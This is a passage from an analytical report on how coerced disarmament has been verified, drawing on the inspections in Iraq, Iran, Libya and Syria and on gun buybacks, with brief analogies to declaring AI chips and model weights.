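Inspectors checked the last figure by digging up the wreckage. Missile engines are solid metal and can survive an explosion, and the team found evidence of 83 of the 85. UNSCOM could therefore account for 817 of the 819 missiles, leaving about 0.25 per cent unaccounted for. It was less successful with parts that Iraq could have made itself, and it never recovered the remains of about 50 conventional warheads.

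Import records also exposed the biological programme. Suppliers' figures showed that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a food for bacteria, in 1988. Iraq said it was for hospitals, but Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, and by early 1995 inspectors could not find about 17 tonnes of it. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for military purposes, though it still denied putting them into weapons.

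A few weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials knew he would talk to inspectors, so they quickly admitted that they had filled bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and that in 1990 they had started a crash programme to make a nuclear bomb from reactor fuel. They also took inspectors to a chicken farm where boxes held more than half a million pages of documents, and blamed Kamel for hiding them.

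Kamel told the inspectors that he had ordered all the weapons destroyed in 1991. This was broadly true, but the new documents proved that Iraq had lied for four years. UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had concealed its programmes, which meant asking for access to the security services that had hidden them.

By the end of 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of the 48 missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 3,000 tonnes of the ingredients for making it. It also had Al-Hakam, Iraq's main factory for biological agents, demolished. The IAEA had removed the last known material usable in a nuclear bomb by February 1994 and found no sign that Iraq could still produce more.

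Inspectors monitored the remaining factories with cameras, chemical sensors and repeated visits, and tagged important equipment. From 1996, countries that sold Iraq equipment with both civilian and military uses had to report the sales, so that inspectors could compare their reports with Iraq's. Interviews helped explain gaps in the documents, though scientists usually spoke with government minders in the room.

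Even so, inspectors never closed several of the accounts:

| Item | What remained unexplained |
|---|---|
| Chemical bombs | An air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer on Iran than it claimed |
| Mustard gas shells | Iraq reported losing 550 after the 1991 war |
| VX nerve agent | Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed about 1.5 tonnes |
| Anthrax | Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed the 8,500 litres it declared, or that it had made no more |

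The missing bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, more than UNSCOM had destroyed. But that figure was the difference between two wartime totals, either of which might have been wrong, so it was not evidence that anyone had seen a hidden stock. Hans Blix, who led the inspections in 2002 and 2003, told the Security Council that he had to treat the bombs as unaccounted for unless Iraq produced evidence to the contrary. Governments that already believed Iraq was hiding weapons tended to take this as confirmation.

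### The end of inspections and their return

Through 1997 and 1998 Iraq repeatedly blocked inspectors, especially at sites connected with Saddam's security. In August 1998 it stopped cooperating with new inspections, and at the end of October it also stopped the monitoring. It resumed cooperation in November under threat of attack, but soon obstructed inspectors again. On 16 December the inspectors left, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. Press reports soon afterwards revealed that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces.

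The strikes hit known missile factories and security sites. They also ended nearly eight years of inspections, and for almost four years no inspectors were in Iraq to check new purchases or ask about old ones. Western intelligence agencies had to guess what Iraq had done with its old equipment and expertise.

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and threatened serious consequences if it did not. Iraq let inspectors return as American forces gathered nearby. It submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, most of which repeated earlier declarations. In less than four months, Blix's teams carried out 731 inspections and found no banned stockpile. They supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the range limit. Iraq also dug up a site where it claimed to have destroyed biological bombs in 1991, and the recovered remains brought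 the number of bombs accounted for to 128 out of 157.

The excavation was useful because it produced physical evidence for a claim that Iraq could not document. It might have resolved more of the old questions, but the inspectors had to leave on 18 March 2003, and the invasion began two days later.

Soon after the coalition toppled the government, it became clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction (Helfont 2023, *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*). The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led search team, reported in 2004 that in 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme. American troops later came across about 5,000 old chemical shells, warheads and bombs, some of which injured them. These dated from before the 1991 war, and many were badly corroded, so they were not the active arsenal that the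 invading governments had described. The discoveries show that even an occupying army took years to find everything.

Coercion had therefore mostly succeeded in removing the weapons, but it had not convinced the people applying it that the weapons were gone. Iraq cheated at first, as the theory of inspection games predicts for a holder that values its weapons and can hide them. The risk that inspectors would find undeclared weapons then gave it a strong reason to get rid of them, but because it did so in secret, its later compliance was almost impossible to prove.

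### Why Iraq could not come clean

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains why Iraq's leaders doubted that a full confession would end the sanctions, even though they no longer had the weapons. Revealing more would confirm that earlier declarations had been false and make other governments less likely to lift the sanctions, but continuing to deny everything would also keep the sanctions in place. Much of the argument inside the Iraqi government was over how much to admit.

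Suppose the end of sanctions is worth 10 to a government, and confessing would bring new penalties and demands that do it 3 worth of harm. If it stays silent, sanctions have a 10 per cent chance of ending anyway, so silence is worth 1 on average. Confessing is better only if it raises the chance of relief above 40 per cent. If an amnesty removed the new penalties and demands, any chance above 10 per cent would be enough. But if the other side intends to keep the sanctions whatever happens, the government gains nothing by confessing.

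The commitment problem was severe in Iraq's case because American policy gave it reason to doubt that disarming would end the pressure on it. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the argument that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations, and the following year Congress made it US policy to support Saddam's removal. Iraq also had reason for doubt from 1995, when inspections became more intrusive after its largest disclosure and the embargo remained. American officials could fairly reply that Iraq had made that disclosure only because a defector was about to reveal the information.

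Braut-Hegghammer adds that Saddam could not be sure his officials followed his orders or told him the truth, which economists call a principal-agent problem. She also uses Iraqi primary sources to describe officials disagreeing about what to disclose and what to deny. A false declaration might therefore come from a scientist protecting himself, even if the leadership wanted a true one.

The Iraq Survey Group learned that members of Iraq's biological programme had dumped deactivated anthrax within sight of one of Saddam's main palaces in 1991. They were too frightened to tell the government, so Iraq could not give inspectors an accurate account of the missing anthrax. Tougher sanctions were unlikely to fix this, because those staff feared Saddam more than they feared the UN.

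In late 2002 Iraqi commanders were also trying to make sure that no traces of old weapons remained for inspectors to find. The United States intercepted an order to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions and presented it to the Security Council as evidence of concealment. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who studied captured Iraqi records for the US military, concluded that such messages probably reflected an effort to comply, though someone hiding evidence would have given much the same order.

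### Whether Saddam wanted to be doubted

The best-known rival explanation is that Saddam deliberately let his enemies believe he might still have weapons. Iran was the most obvious enemy to mislead, since it had fought Iraq for eight years and was regaining strength while Iraq was under embargo. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interrogator, George Piro, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his obstruction of inspectors.

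This may be partly true, but Saddam was a prisoner when he said it, and he had an obvious interest in making a disastrous decision sound like strategy. In public, his government consistently denied having the weapons. In its last months it let inspectors into presidential palaces, destroyed missiles it badly wanted to keep and dug up old bombs to prove they no longer worked. If Saddam had been relying mainly on doubt about the weapons to protect him, he probably would not have tried so hard to remove that doubt while an invasion force assembled.

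Saddam's fear for his own safety better explains the obstruction of the late 1990s. The organisations that had hidden weapons also guarded him, so investigating how they hid them could reveal his movements and how his bodyguards communicated. Coe and Vaynman likewise attribute much of Iraq's resistance to the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Later reports of American eavesdropping showed that the danger was real.

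The explanations can all be partly right at different times. The cheater's dilemma seems the most useful because it explains why Iraq's accounts stayed incomplete even when it was trying to cooperate. It also suggests that a regime that forces companies to declare AI chips should give them a period to correct false declarations without punishment. The corrections would need their own checks, or companies could cheat on the first declaration without risking punishment.

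### What inspectors knew about Iran's uranium

Iran is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and denies wanting nuclear weapons. By June 2025, however, it had enriched some of its uranium to 60 per cent uranium-235, a level no other non-nuclear-weapon member of the treaty had reached. Weapons generally use about 90 per cent. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates what Iran held on 13 June, the day Israel attacked:

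| Enrichment of the uranium, held as a gas compound | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 |

Iran held another 834.4 kilograms of enriched uranium in other forms. Inspectors had directly verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms in the most dangerous category, and estimated the remaining 8 kilograms, less than 2 per cent, from Iran's information and the plants' past operation. They had visited the underground plant at Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, so their knowledge of these sites was two or three days old.

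Inspectors knew much less about Iran's centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. After the United States withdrew in 2018 from the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran gradually stopped observing its limits. Iran ended inspectors' access to centrifuge workshops in February 2021 and removed the agreement's monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA does not expect ever to find out how many centrifuges Iran made in that period. The use of force therefore caused only some of the present uncertainty.

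On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing for years to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day, Iran told the agency it planned to set up another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to examine it on 13 June, then cancelled because the bombing had begun. A year later, inspectors still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

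### How the strikes cost inspectors their knowledge

The attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States joined on 22 June by striking three nuclear sites. The IAEA judged from satellite images that Fordow had probably suffered very significant damage and that the bombs had extensively damaged the plants at Natanz. Iran's enrichment plants had contained over 20,000 centrifuges. Iranian officials say the damage stopped enrichment, but inspectors cannot confirm this. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

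Uranium is harder to destroy than a hall of delicate machines, and a truck can move containers of it in an afternoon. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any movement of material. The attacks gave Iran a good reason to move its uranium and also stopped inspectors from watching it. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent likely survived the strikes.

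The IAEA stopped its inspections because they had become too dangerous, and Iran agreed to this. Iran separately refused to let them resume normally. On 2 July it enacted a law suspending cooperation. In September, Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all the declared sites, including the damaged ones. UN sanctions returned later that month, and in November Iran ended the agreement after the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding information. By then Iran had let inspectors into most of the undamaged sites but none of the damaged ones.

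The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) explains that inspectors normally check highly enriched uranium every month. Without access, they turned to commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. In February 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to check the tunnels, and Iran refused.

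The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its remaining inspections. In early June its staff returned to the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched fuel from Russia. A year earlier, inspectors could report the amount of uranium to the nearest tenth of a kilogram, but that month Grossi described a "widespread impression" that it was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

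If inspectors return, they may not be able to restore the old accounts completely. The IAEA's benchmark of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for one bomb corresponds to about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. If inspectors recovered 399 kilograms, Iran could claim that the other 42 had escaped from broken containers or lay under a collapsed tunnel. That could well be true, but the missing uranium, though less than a tenth of the stock, would be enough for a bomb after further enrichment.

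An attack on a data centre would create a similar doubt. If the owner had removed some chips beforehand, investigators might not be able to tell from the burned racks how many were missing.

### Demands to surrender the uranium

In June 2026 President Trump wanted Iran to hand its enriched uranium to the United States, according to JNS's *IAEA 'can't provide any information' on Tehran's enriched uranium*. On 17 June he and Iran's president signed a memorandum with weaker terms. American officials quoted in WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) said Iran would at minimum have to dilute the uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The two sides still had to negotiate a final agreement.

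Dilution means mixing highly enriched uranium with natural or less enriched uranium. Iran would need to add about 8.4 tonnes of natural uranium to bring the 440.9 kilograms down to 3.67 per cent, the limit in the 2015 agreement. It would keep the material, but would have to enrich it again before it could make a bomb. Dilution is much easier to present as a compromise than handing a national asset to an enemy. Iran could reverse it if it has kept enough centrifuges, and inspectors do not know how many it has.

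A dispute soon arose over who should move first under the memorandum. Grossi indicated on 24 June that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said this could happen only after a final deal, according to News Channel 5 Nashville's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, and Iran said on 19 July that the United States had stopped carrying out its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind. The IAEA's November report, published in Persian as Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), describes this sequence.

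Taking the uranium by force would also be difficult. *Αποκάλυψη CNN* (Καϊσερλίδης, 2026) relays an American report that Iran had fortified and mined the storage sites and that Trump had paused a plan to seize the material. If the report is right, in June the uranium was still where the planners expected it. But Iran could also have fortified the tunnels after emptying them, to keep attention there.

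By October Iran's public position had hardened. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said Iran would neither stop enriching uranium nor hand it over, although other Iranian authorities had said they could agree to dilute it, according to The Korea Times' *Iran will not abandon uranium enrichment or hand over its uranium* (2026). Mint's *Iran-US war* reported that Mohsen Rezaei, a senior security official, ruled out sending even a gram abroad and demanded that the United States meet all of Iran's conditions before negotiations.

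The IAEA's board had meanwhile referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. The agency reported on 13 November that it could not locate the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, but it has not found that Iran diverted any of it.

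Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran replies that it cannot allow normal inspections while the United States threatens to bomb the same sites again. It also objects to a US reward of $20 million for information about its nuclear work, which it says might encourage inspectors to spy.

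Iran's silence about where its uranium is provides only weak evidence of whether it has a secret bomb project. Iran would keep inspectors away if it were building a bomb, but it might also do so if it had only moved the uranium to safety, because telling the IAEA the location could help an enemy find and destroy it. Iraq's leaders also had reason to fear that disclosure would bring more punishment, even though they no longer had the banned weapons.

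Grossi has suggested returning inspectors gradually and reconsidering the Cairo procedures for the damaged sites. Iran's deputy foreign minister has insisted that inspectors cannot enter those sites until the war ends permanently and the United States meets Iran's conditions. At the end of November, Trump suggested he would give Iran until the new year to agree to a peace deal, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*.

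## Chemical weapons surrendered under threat in Libya and Syria

Libya in 2003 and Syria in 2013 agreed under pressure to give up their chemical weapons, and inspectors eventually confirmed the destruction of everything they had first declared. But both governments had kept some munitions that they did not declare, which inspectors saw only after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 and Bashar al-Assad in 2024.

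### Why Libya agreed

On 19 December 2003 Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Libya had approached British intelligence in March, as American and British troops prepared to invade Iraq, and the three governments had been talking in secret ever since. In October the United States and its allies had diverted a German-owned ship to Italy and removed thousands of centrifuge parts that A. Q. Khan's network was sending to Libya.

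Members of George W. Bush's administration credited Libya's disarmament to the invasion of Iraq, which had shown Gaddafi what might happen to him. Martin Indyk, a senior official under Bill Clinton, disagreed, pointing out that Libya had offered to give up its chemical weapons in secret talks in 1999, when nobody was threatening to invade. The Americans had set the offer aside because they first wanted to settle the case of the 1988 airliner bombing over Lockerbie, Scotland.

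A third explanation is sanctions. The UN imposed them in 1992 over the bombing and lifted them in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility and agreed to pay the families up to $2.7 billion. American sanctions remained and kept US oil companies and their equipment out of Libya's ageing oilfields.

None of these explanations fits all the dates. Sanctions and negotiation help explain why Libya was willing to bargain before the Iraq war, but it was still buying centrifuge parts in 2003. Fear of invasion may explain the timing of the final decision but not the offer four years earlier. In "Who 'Won' Libya?" (2005), Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock concluded that threats worked because the United States and Britain combined them with rewards and demanded a change of policy rather than of government. This account seems the most convincing, because Gaddafi could expect to stay in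 power if he complied, whereas Saddam Hussein had good reason to doubt that he would.

### What Libya gave up and what it kept

Libya's nuclear equipment left the country quickly. In January 2004 an aircraft carried about 25 tonnes of documents and components to Tennessee, and in March a ship took roughly 1,000 tonnes more, including centrifuge parts and missiles. The IAEA could check Libya's account of its purchases against information from members of the network that had supplied it. As with Iraq's imported missiles, the existence of a foreign supplier made verification easier.

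The chemical weapons stayed in Libya. Early in 2004 the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them, and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas, some 1,400 tonnes of precursors (ingredients for chemical agents) and more than 3,300 empty bombs. Within days, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, watched workers crush the bombs with bulldozers.

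Destroying the mustard gas took much longer. Libya started only in October 2010 and had destroyed about half by February 2011, when heating equipment broke down and the work stopped. An uprising began that month, NATO intervened in March, and rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

In November 2011 the new authorities told the OPCW about chemical weapons that Gaddafi's government had never declared. Inspectors who visited in January 2012 confirmed that these included several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard gas. Libya finished destroying its mustard gas, including the newly declared shells, in early 2014. In 2016 a Danish ship took the last 500 tonnes or so of precursors away for destruction in Germany.

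It isn't clear why Gaddafi's government kept the shells. It may have wanted a small reserve, or it may have lost track of them. Careless record-keeping is a weaker explanation for hundreds of filled shells than for a few drums of ingredients.

Inspectors had been visiting Libya's declared sites for seven years without discovering the shells. Under the Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it. Unlike MIRI's draft treaty on AI, the Convention gives no country a veto. But no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection.

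### The lesson other governments say they learned

North Korea's foreign ministry claimed in March 2011, days after the NATO bombing began, that the West had coaxed Libya into disarming and then attacked it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, made a similar point that month about Gaddafi handing over his nuclear equipment. In 2018, when the US national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea, its officials reacted so angrily that President Trump briefly cancelled a planned summit with Kim Jong Un.

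These statements are good evidence that officials noticed Gaddafi's fate and found it useful in argument, but weaker evidence that it changed any decision. North Korea had tested nuclear bombs in 2006 and 2009, so it had decided to build them before Gaddafi fell. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention two years after his death, and Iran accepted strict limits and shipped out most of its enriched uranium in 2015, four years after it. Perhaps all three would have given up more, or asked for less in return, if Gaddafi had survived, but no clear case has come to light in which a government was ready to disarm and changed its mind because of Libya.

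It is also doubtful that keeping the nuclear programme would have saved Gaddafi. In 2003 most of Libya's centrifuges were still in boxes, and the country might not have had a bomb by 2011. His government still had more than 10 tonnes of mustard gas that year, but this did not deter NATO from intervening.

Even so, the commitment problem is real. The United States and Britain gave Libya trade and diplomatic relations in return for disarming, but they could not credibly promise never to side with a future rebellion.

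### Syria joins the treaty

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs outside Damascus. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* gives estimates of 1,144 to 1,466 deaths. President Barack Obama threatened air strikes against Assad's government, which denied responsibility.

Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and the strikes did not take place. Syria joined the Convention on 14 September, and the Security Council made the plan binding on 27 September. AP (2026) describes joining as a way to ward off the air strikes. So the surrender was coerced, and the threat produced a commitment in less than four weeks.

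Syria disclosed 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern politics. Inspectors reached 21 of the sites by the end of October 2013, during a civil war. The fighting made the other two too dangerous to visit, so Syrian staff took sealed cameras into one of them, near Aleppo, and the inspectors examined the footage.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of them precursors. The last of the stock left the port of Latakia in June 2014, more than four months late. An American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea that summer, and plants in several countries destroyed most of the rest by January 2016. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Assad's government had declared.

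Removing the chemicals from Syria before destroying them was important because it kept the government from taking them back once the threat of air strikes had faded. But this safeguard covered only the chemicals Syria had declared.

### Testing Syria's declaration

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to find out whether the list was complete. The team examined documents, visited sites, interviewed people who had worked in the programme and took samples for analysis in independent laboratories. It then asked Syrian officials to explain anything that did not match the declaration. If their explanation revealed something new, Syria amended the declaration, and the team checked the amended version.

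Samples can reveal an omission even when a holder has destroyed the records. In late 2014 and early 2015, inspectors reportedly found traces connected with the nerve agents sarin and VX at a military research site where Syria had not declared any such work. Such traces show that something is missing from the declaration, but not how much agent there was. A clean sample proves very little, because the inspectors may have sampled the wrong room.

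Syria had made 17 amendments by September 2021, according to Al-Bab (2021). By October 2024 it had made 20, acknowledging parts of the programme it had not previously disclosed, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), which documents abuses in the war. Honest errors should include both overstatements and understatements of the programme, but these amendments mostly corrected understatements.

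The OPCW had raised 26 issues about Syria's declaration since 2014 and settled only seven by May 2026, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. Reuters reported in 2017 that the unexplained items included at least 2,000 bomb casings, which Syria claimed it had converted to conventional weapons and then used or destroyed. This was plausible during a civil war, but inspectors could not check it because they could not count bombs that had already exploded.

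Assad's government also became less cooperative over time. One issue still open in 2021 concerned al-Nasiriyah 1, an underground site that Syria had declared as a former production facility. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had hit the site a month earlier. It said the strike had destroyed two chlorine cylinders that investigators had examined in connection with a chemical attack carried out after Syria declared its weapons. The investigators had last seen the cylinders stored at a different location.

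### Attacks after the surrender

The most damaging evidence against Syria's declaration came from a sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017, which killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the OPCW and the UN blamed Assad's government for the attack. They compared the sarin's chemical impurities with samples from the stock that Syria had surrendered, and concluded that the sarin was very probably made with a precursor from the same stock. Syria therefore appeared to have kept some of that precursor, or failed to stop someone else from keeping it, despite supposedly surrendering all of it.

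OPCW investigators later attributed other attacks to the government, including several with sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017 and one with chlorine at Saraqib in February 2018. Islamic State also used chemical weapons in the war, so investigators had to determine separately who was responsible for each attack.

Sarin has almost no civilian use, so a government that uses it after surrendering its chemical weapons must have hidden some or made more. A chlorine attack does not prove this, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical used to purify water. Syria could lawfully keep large amounts of it, and had to declare it only if it intended to use it as a weapon. Even an honest surrender in 2014 would have left the government able to carry out chlorine attacks. AI chips present the same difficulty if their owners may keep them for permitted work.

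In July 2020 the OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons, reveal the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, which AP reported was for the repeated use of toxic gas. They had never punished a state this way before. Losing a vote was a far milder penalty than the air strikes threatened in 2013, and Assad's government stayed uncooperative, roughly as the enforcement school would predict once the original pressure eased.

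The threat of force still removed most of Syria's chemical arsenal, although it left no one with a reliable estimate of what remained. The hundreds of tonnes of precursors shipped out in 2014 could no longer be made into sarin, and the government afterwards relied mostly on chlorine, which is much less lethal.

### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

The new authorities under Ahmed al-Sharaa, a former rebel commander, let inspectors back in. In March and April 2025 the inspectors visited a dozen sites around Damascus, including parts of the research centre long suspected of running the programme, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). The OPCW believes over 100 places may have been involved in the programme, besides the 26 that Syria had declared by May 2026.

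By then inspectors had visited more than 20 of these additional places and taken 19 samples. Some came from buried, corroded barrels, and laboratories found two chemical warfare agents in them. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria reported them, and the army opened an investigation. Syria had also handed over 37 boxes of documents. The OPCW judged that at least four of the places it had visited might belong in the declaration.

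The largest discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites in central Syria and near the coast. They also found chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. UN News' *Syria* reported that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, and that France had warned the find was "only just beginning to reveal" the hidden programme.

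In June Syria amended the declaration again, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, some empty munitions and two storage sites, at Al-Qutayfah and near Homs. Europa Press' *La ONU anuncia que Siria ha empezado a destruir armas químicas* reports that inspectors confirmed the newly declared inventories were accurate. This did not establish that the whole declaration was complete. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014.

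Most of this information became available because the people who revealed it were not the ones who had hidden it. Iraq's leaders feared that a full confession would bring them more punishment, whereas al-Sharaa's government could blame its enemy for every shell it reported and improve its standing abroad. On 9 July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights by consensus, a day after the United States announced that it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Syria had not met the conditions set in 2020, but OPCW members had agreed in November 2025 to let the Executive Council restore Syria's rights based on its progress.

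The new government's interest in blaming Assad is also a reason to check its reports. The UN ambassador of Russia, Assad's old ally, accused the OPCW of politicising its work and expressed "reasonable doubts" about findings against the former government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). But inspectors examined the munitions directly, and the laboratory results do not depend on the new government's word. Assad's government had also admitted many omissions in its own amendments.

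The remaining work is difficult even with a cooperative government. Inspectors left Syria in March 2026 because of fighting in the region and returned only when it eased. Syria's UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, said in September that Israeli attacks had at times completely halted the destruction work and forced inspectors to cancel visits. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* lists other obstacles: land mines, damaged buildings, and records that Assad's officials hid or destroyed.

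Destroying old munitions can also destroy evidence needed in court. Syria was holding 18 suspects in October, and the OPCW wants its plans for faster destruction to preserve evidence of past attacks.

The search in Syria continues. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition, OPCW director-general Sabrina Dallafior told the treaty's members on 24 November that earlier that month a team had identified more equipment probably connected with making or using chemical weapons. Syria asked the same meeting for a timetable to complete the inspections and end the exceptional measures against it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

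### Two measures of compliance

After 2014 it was true that Syria had surrendered 100 per cent of its declared chemicals, and some people on social media took this to mean that it had no chemical weapons left. They were confusing two measures:

- **Share of declared items destroyed:** the amount destroyed divided by the amount declared.
- **Share of all items declared:** the amount declared divided by everything the holder had.

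Inspectors can calculate the share of the declared stockpile that has been destroyed because they have the declaration and can watch the destruction. To calculate the share of the whole stockpile that was declared, they need the true total, which a cheating state conceals. The table shows both measures for invented amounts that Syria might have left out of its declaration of 1,308 tonnes.

| Hidden chemicals | Share of declared chemicals destroyed | Share of all chemicals declared |
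|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10 tonnes | 100% | 99.2% |
| 100 tonnes | 100% | 92.9% |
| 500 tonnes | 100% | 72.3% |

Inspectors who knew only the first measure could not tell which row described Syria. A high figure for the second measure does not necessarily mean that the danger is small, because 10 tonnes of precursors could make enough sarin for many attacks.

The number of sites gives a rough idea of how uncertain the second measure still is. The 26 sites declared by May 2026 would be 87 per cent of the total if only four of the additional places belonged in the declaration, and 21 per cent if 100 did. These percentages cannot be converted into tonnes, because one site might have held a whole stockpile and another only an office.

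Declaring more weapons or facilities can lower the first measure, the percentage of declared items destroyed. Before June 2026 Syria had destroyed all 27 of its declared production facilities. When it declared another, the figure fell to 27 out of 28, or about 96 per cent, assuming that the new one had not already been destroyed. Libya's percentage for mustard gas also fell when its new government reported the hidden shells. A verification regime that rewarded holders only for the percentage destroyed would therefore discourage them from correcting their declarations.

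To estimate the second measure, inspectors need a total from someone other than the holder, such as a supplier. Syria made its own chemical weapons from ingredients bought from many suppliers, often for apparently civilian purposes, so no single set of records gives the total. The OPCW has begun a complete inventory of Syria's sites, equipment and munitions (OPCW, 2026), but it is working from whatever Assad's officials left behind. With model weights, a developer could truthfully report deleting every copy on its list while keeping one it had never listed.

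## Banned firearms handed in by their owners

A government that bans a type of gun has to collect those guns from thousands of people who bought them legally. Australia, New Zealand and Canada each made it a crime to keep certain guns, paid owners to give them up, and promised not to prosecute owners who complied by a deadline. The surrender is coerced because owners who keep their guns face prosecution, although the payment makes it partly a bargain.

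### Three bans with compensation

| | Australia, 1996–97 | New Zealand, 2019 | Canada, since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Banned guns** | Self-loading rifles, self-loading and pump-action shotguns | Most semi-automatic guns | About 2,500 "assault-style" models |
| **Payment** | Set price for each model | 25 to 95 per cent of a list price, depending on condition | For individuals who declared their guns by 31 March 2026 |
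| **Amnesty** | 12 months | Until 20 December 2019 | Until 90 days after a Supreme Court ruling expected in 2027 |
| **Penalty afterwards** | Set by each state and territory | Up to five years in prison | Loss of gun licence and possible prosecution |
| **Handed in** | About 640,000 | 61,332, including guns modified to make them legal | Not disclosed; individuals declared 68,793 |
| **Estimated number before** | No reliable count of the banned types | 54,910 to 240,000 | 166,555 held by individuals |

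Australia banned some types of gun after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996. Owners who handed in their guns received a little over A$300 million in total, or somewhat less than A$500 a gun. Tasmanian owners had handed in 34,564 guns of the newly banned types by June 1998 (Blake 2005, *Gun Control in Tasmania*). Western Australia collected 53,000 guns in a year (Pearson 2000, *Surrender Arms?*).

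These are large numbers, but nobody knew how many banned guns Australians had owned. *Firearms Legislation in Australia* (Warner and Graycar, 1997) found that governments had almost fully implemented the ban, the registers and the buyback. That finding is about governments, and owners can ignore a scheme even when governments set it up properly.

The buyback gave Australia its first national picture of private gun ownership, with 1.2 million licensed people holding 2.5 million guns (Browne and Tidswell, 1997, *Upset by Lone Gunman's Killing Spree, Australians Turn in Weapons*). If those were the guns left afterwards, the scheme had removed about a fifth of the total. This fraction is not a compliance rate, because most of the 2.5 million guns were legal and an owner who had buried a banned rifle was unlikely to have registered it.

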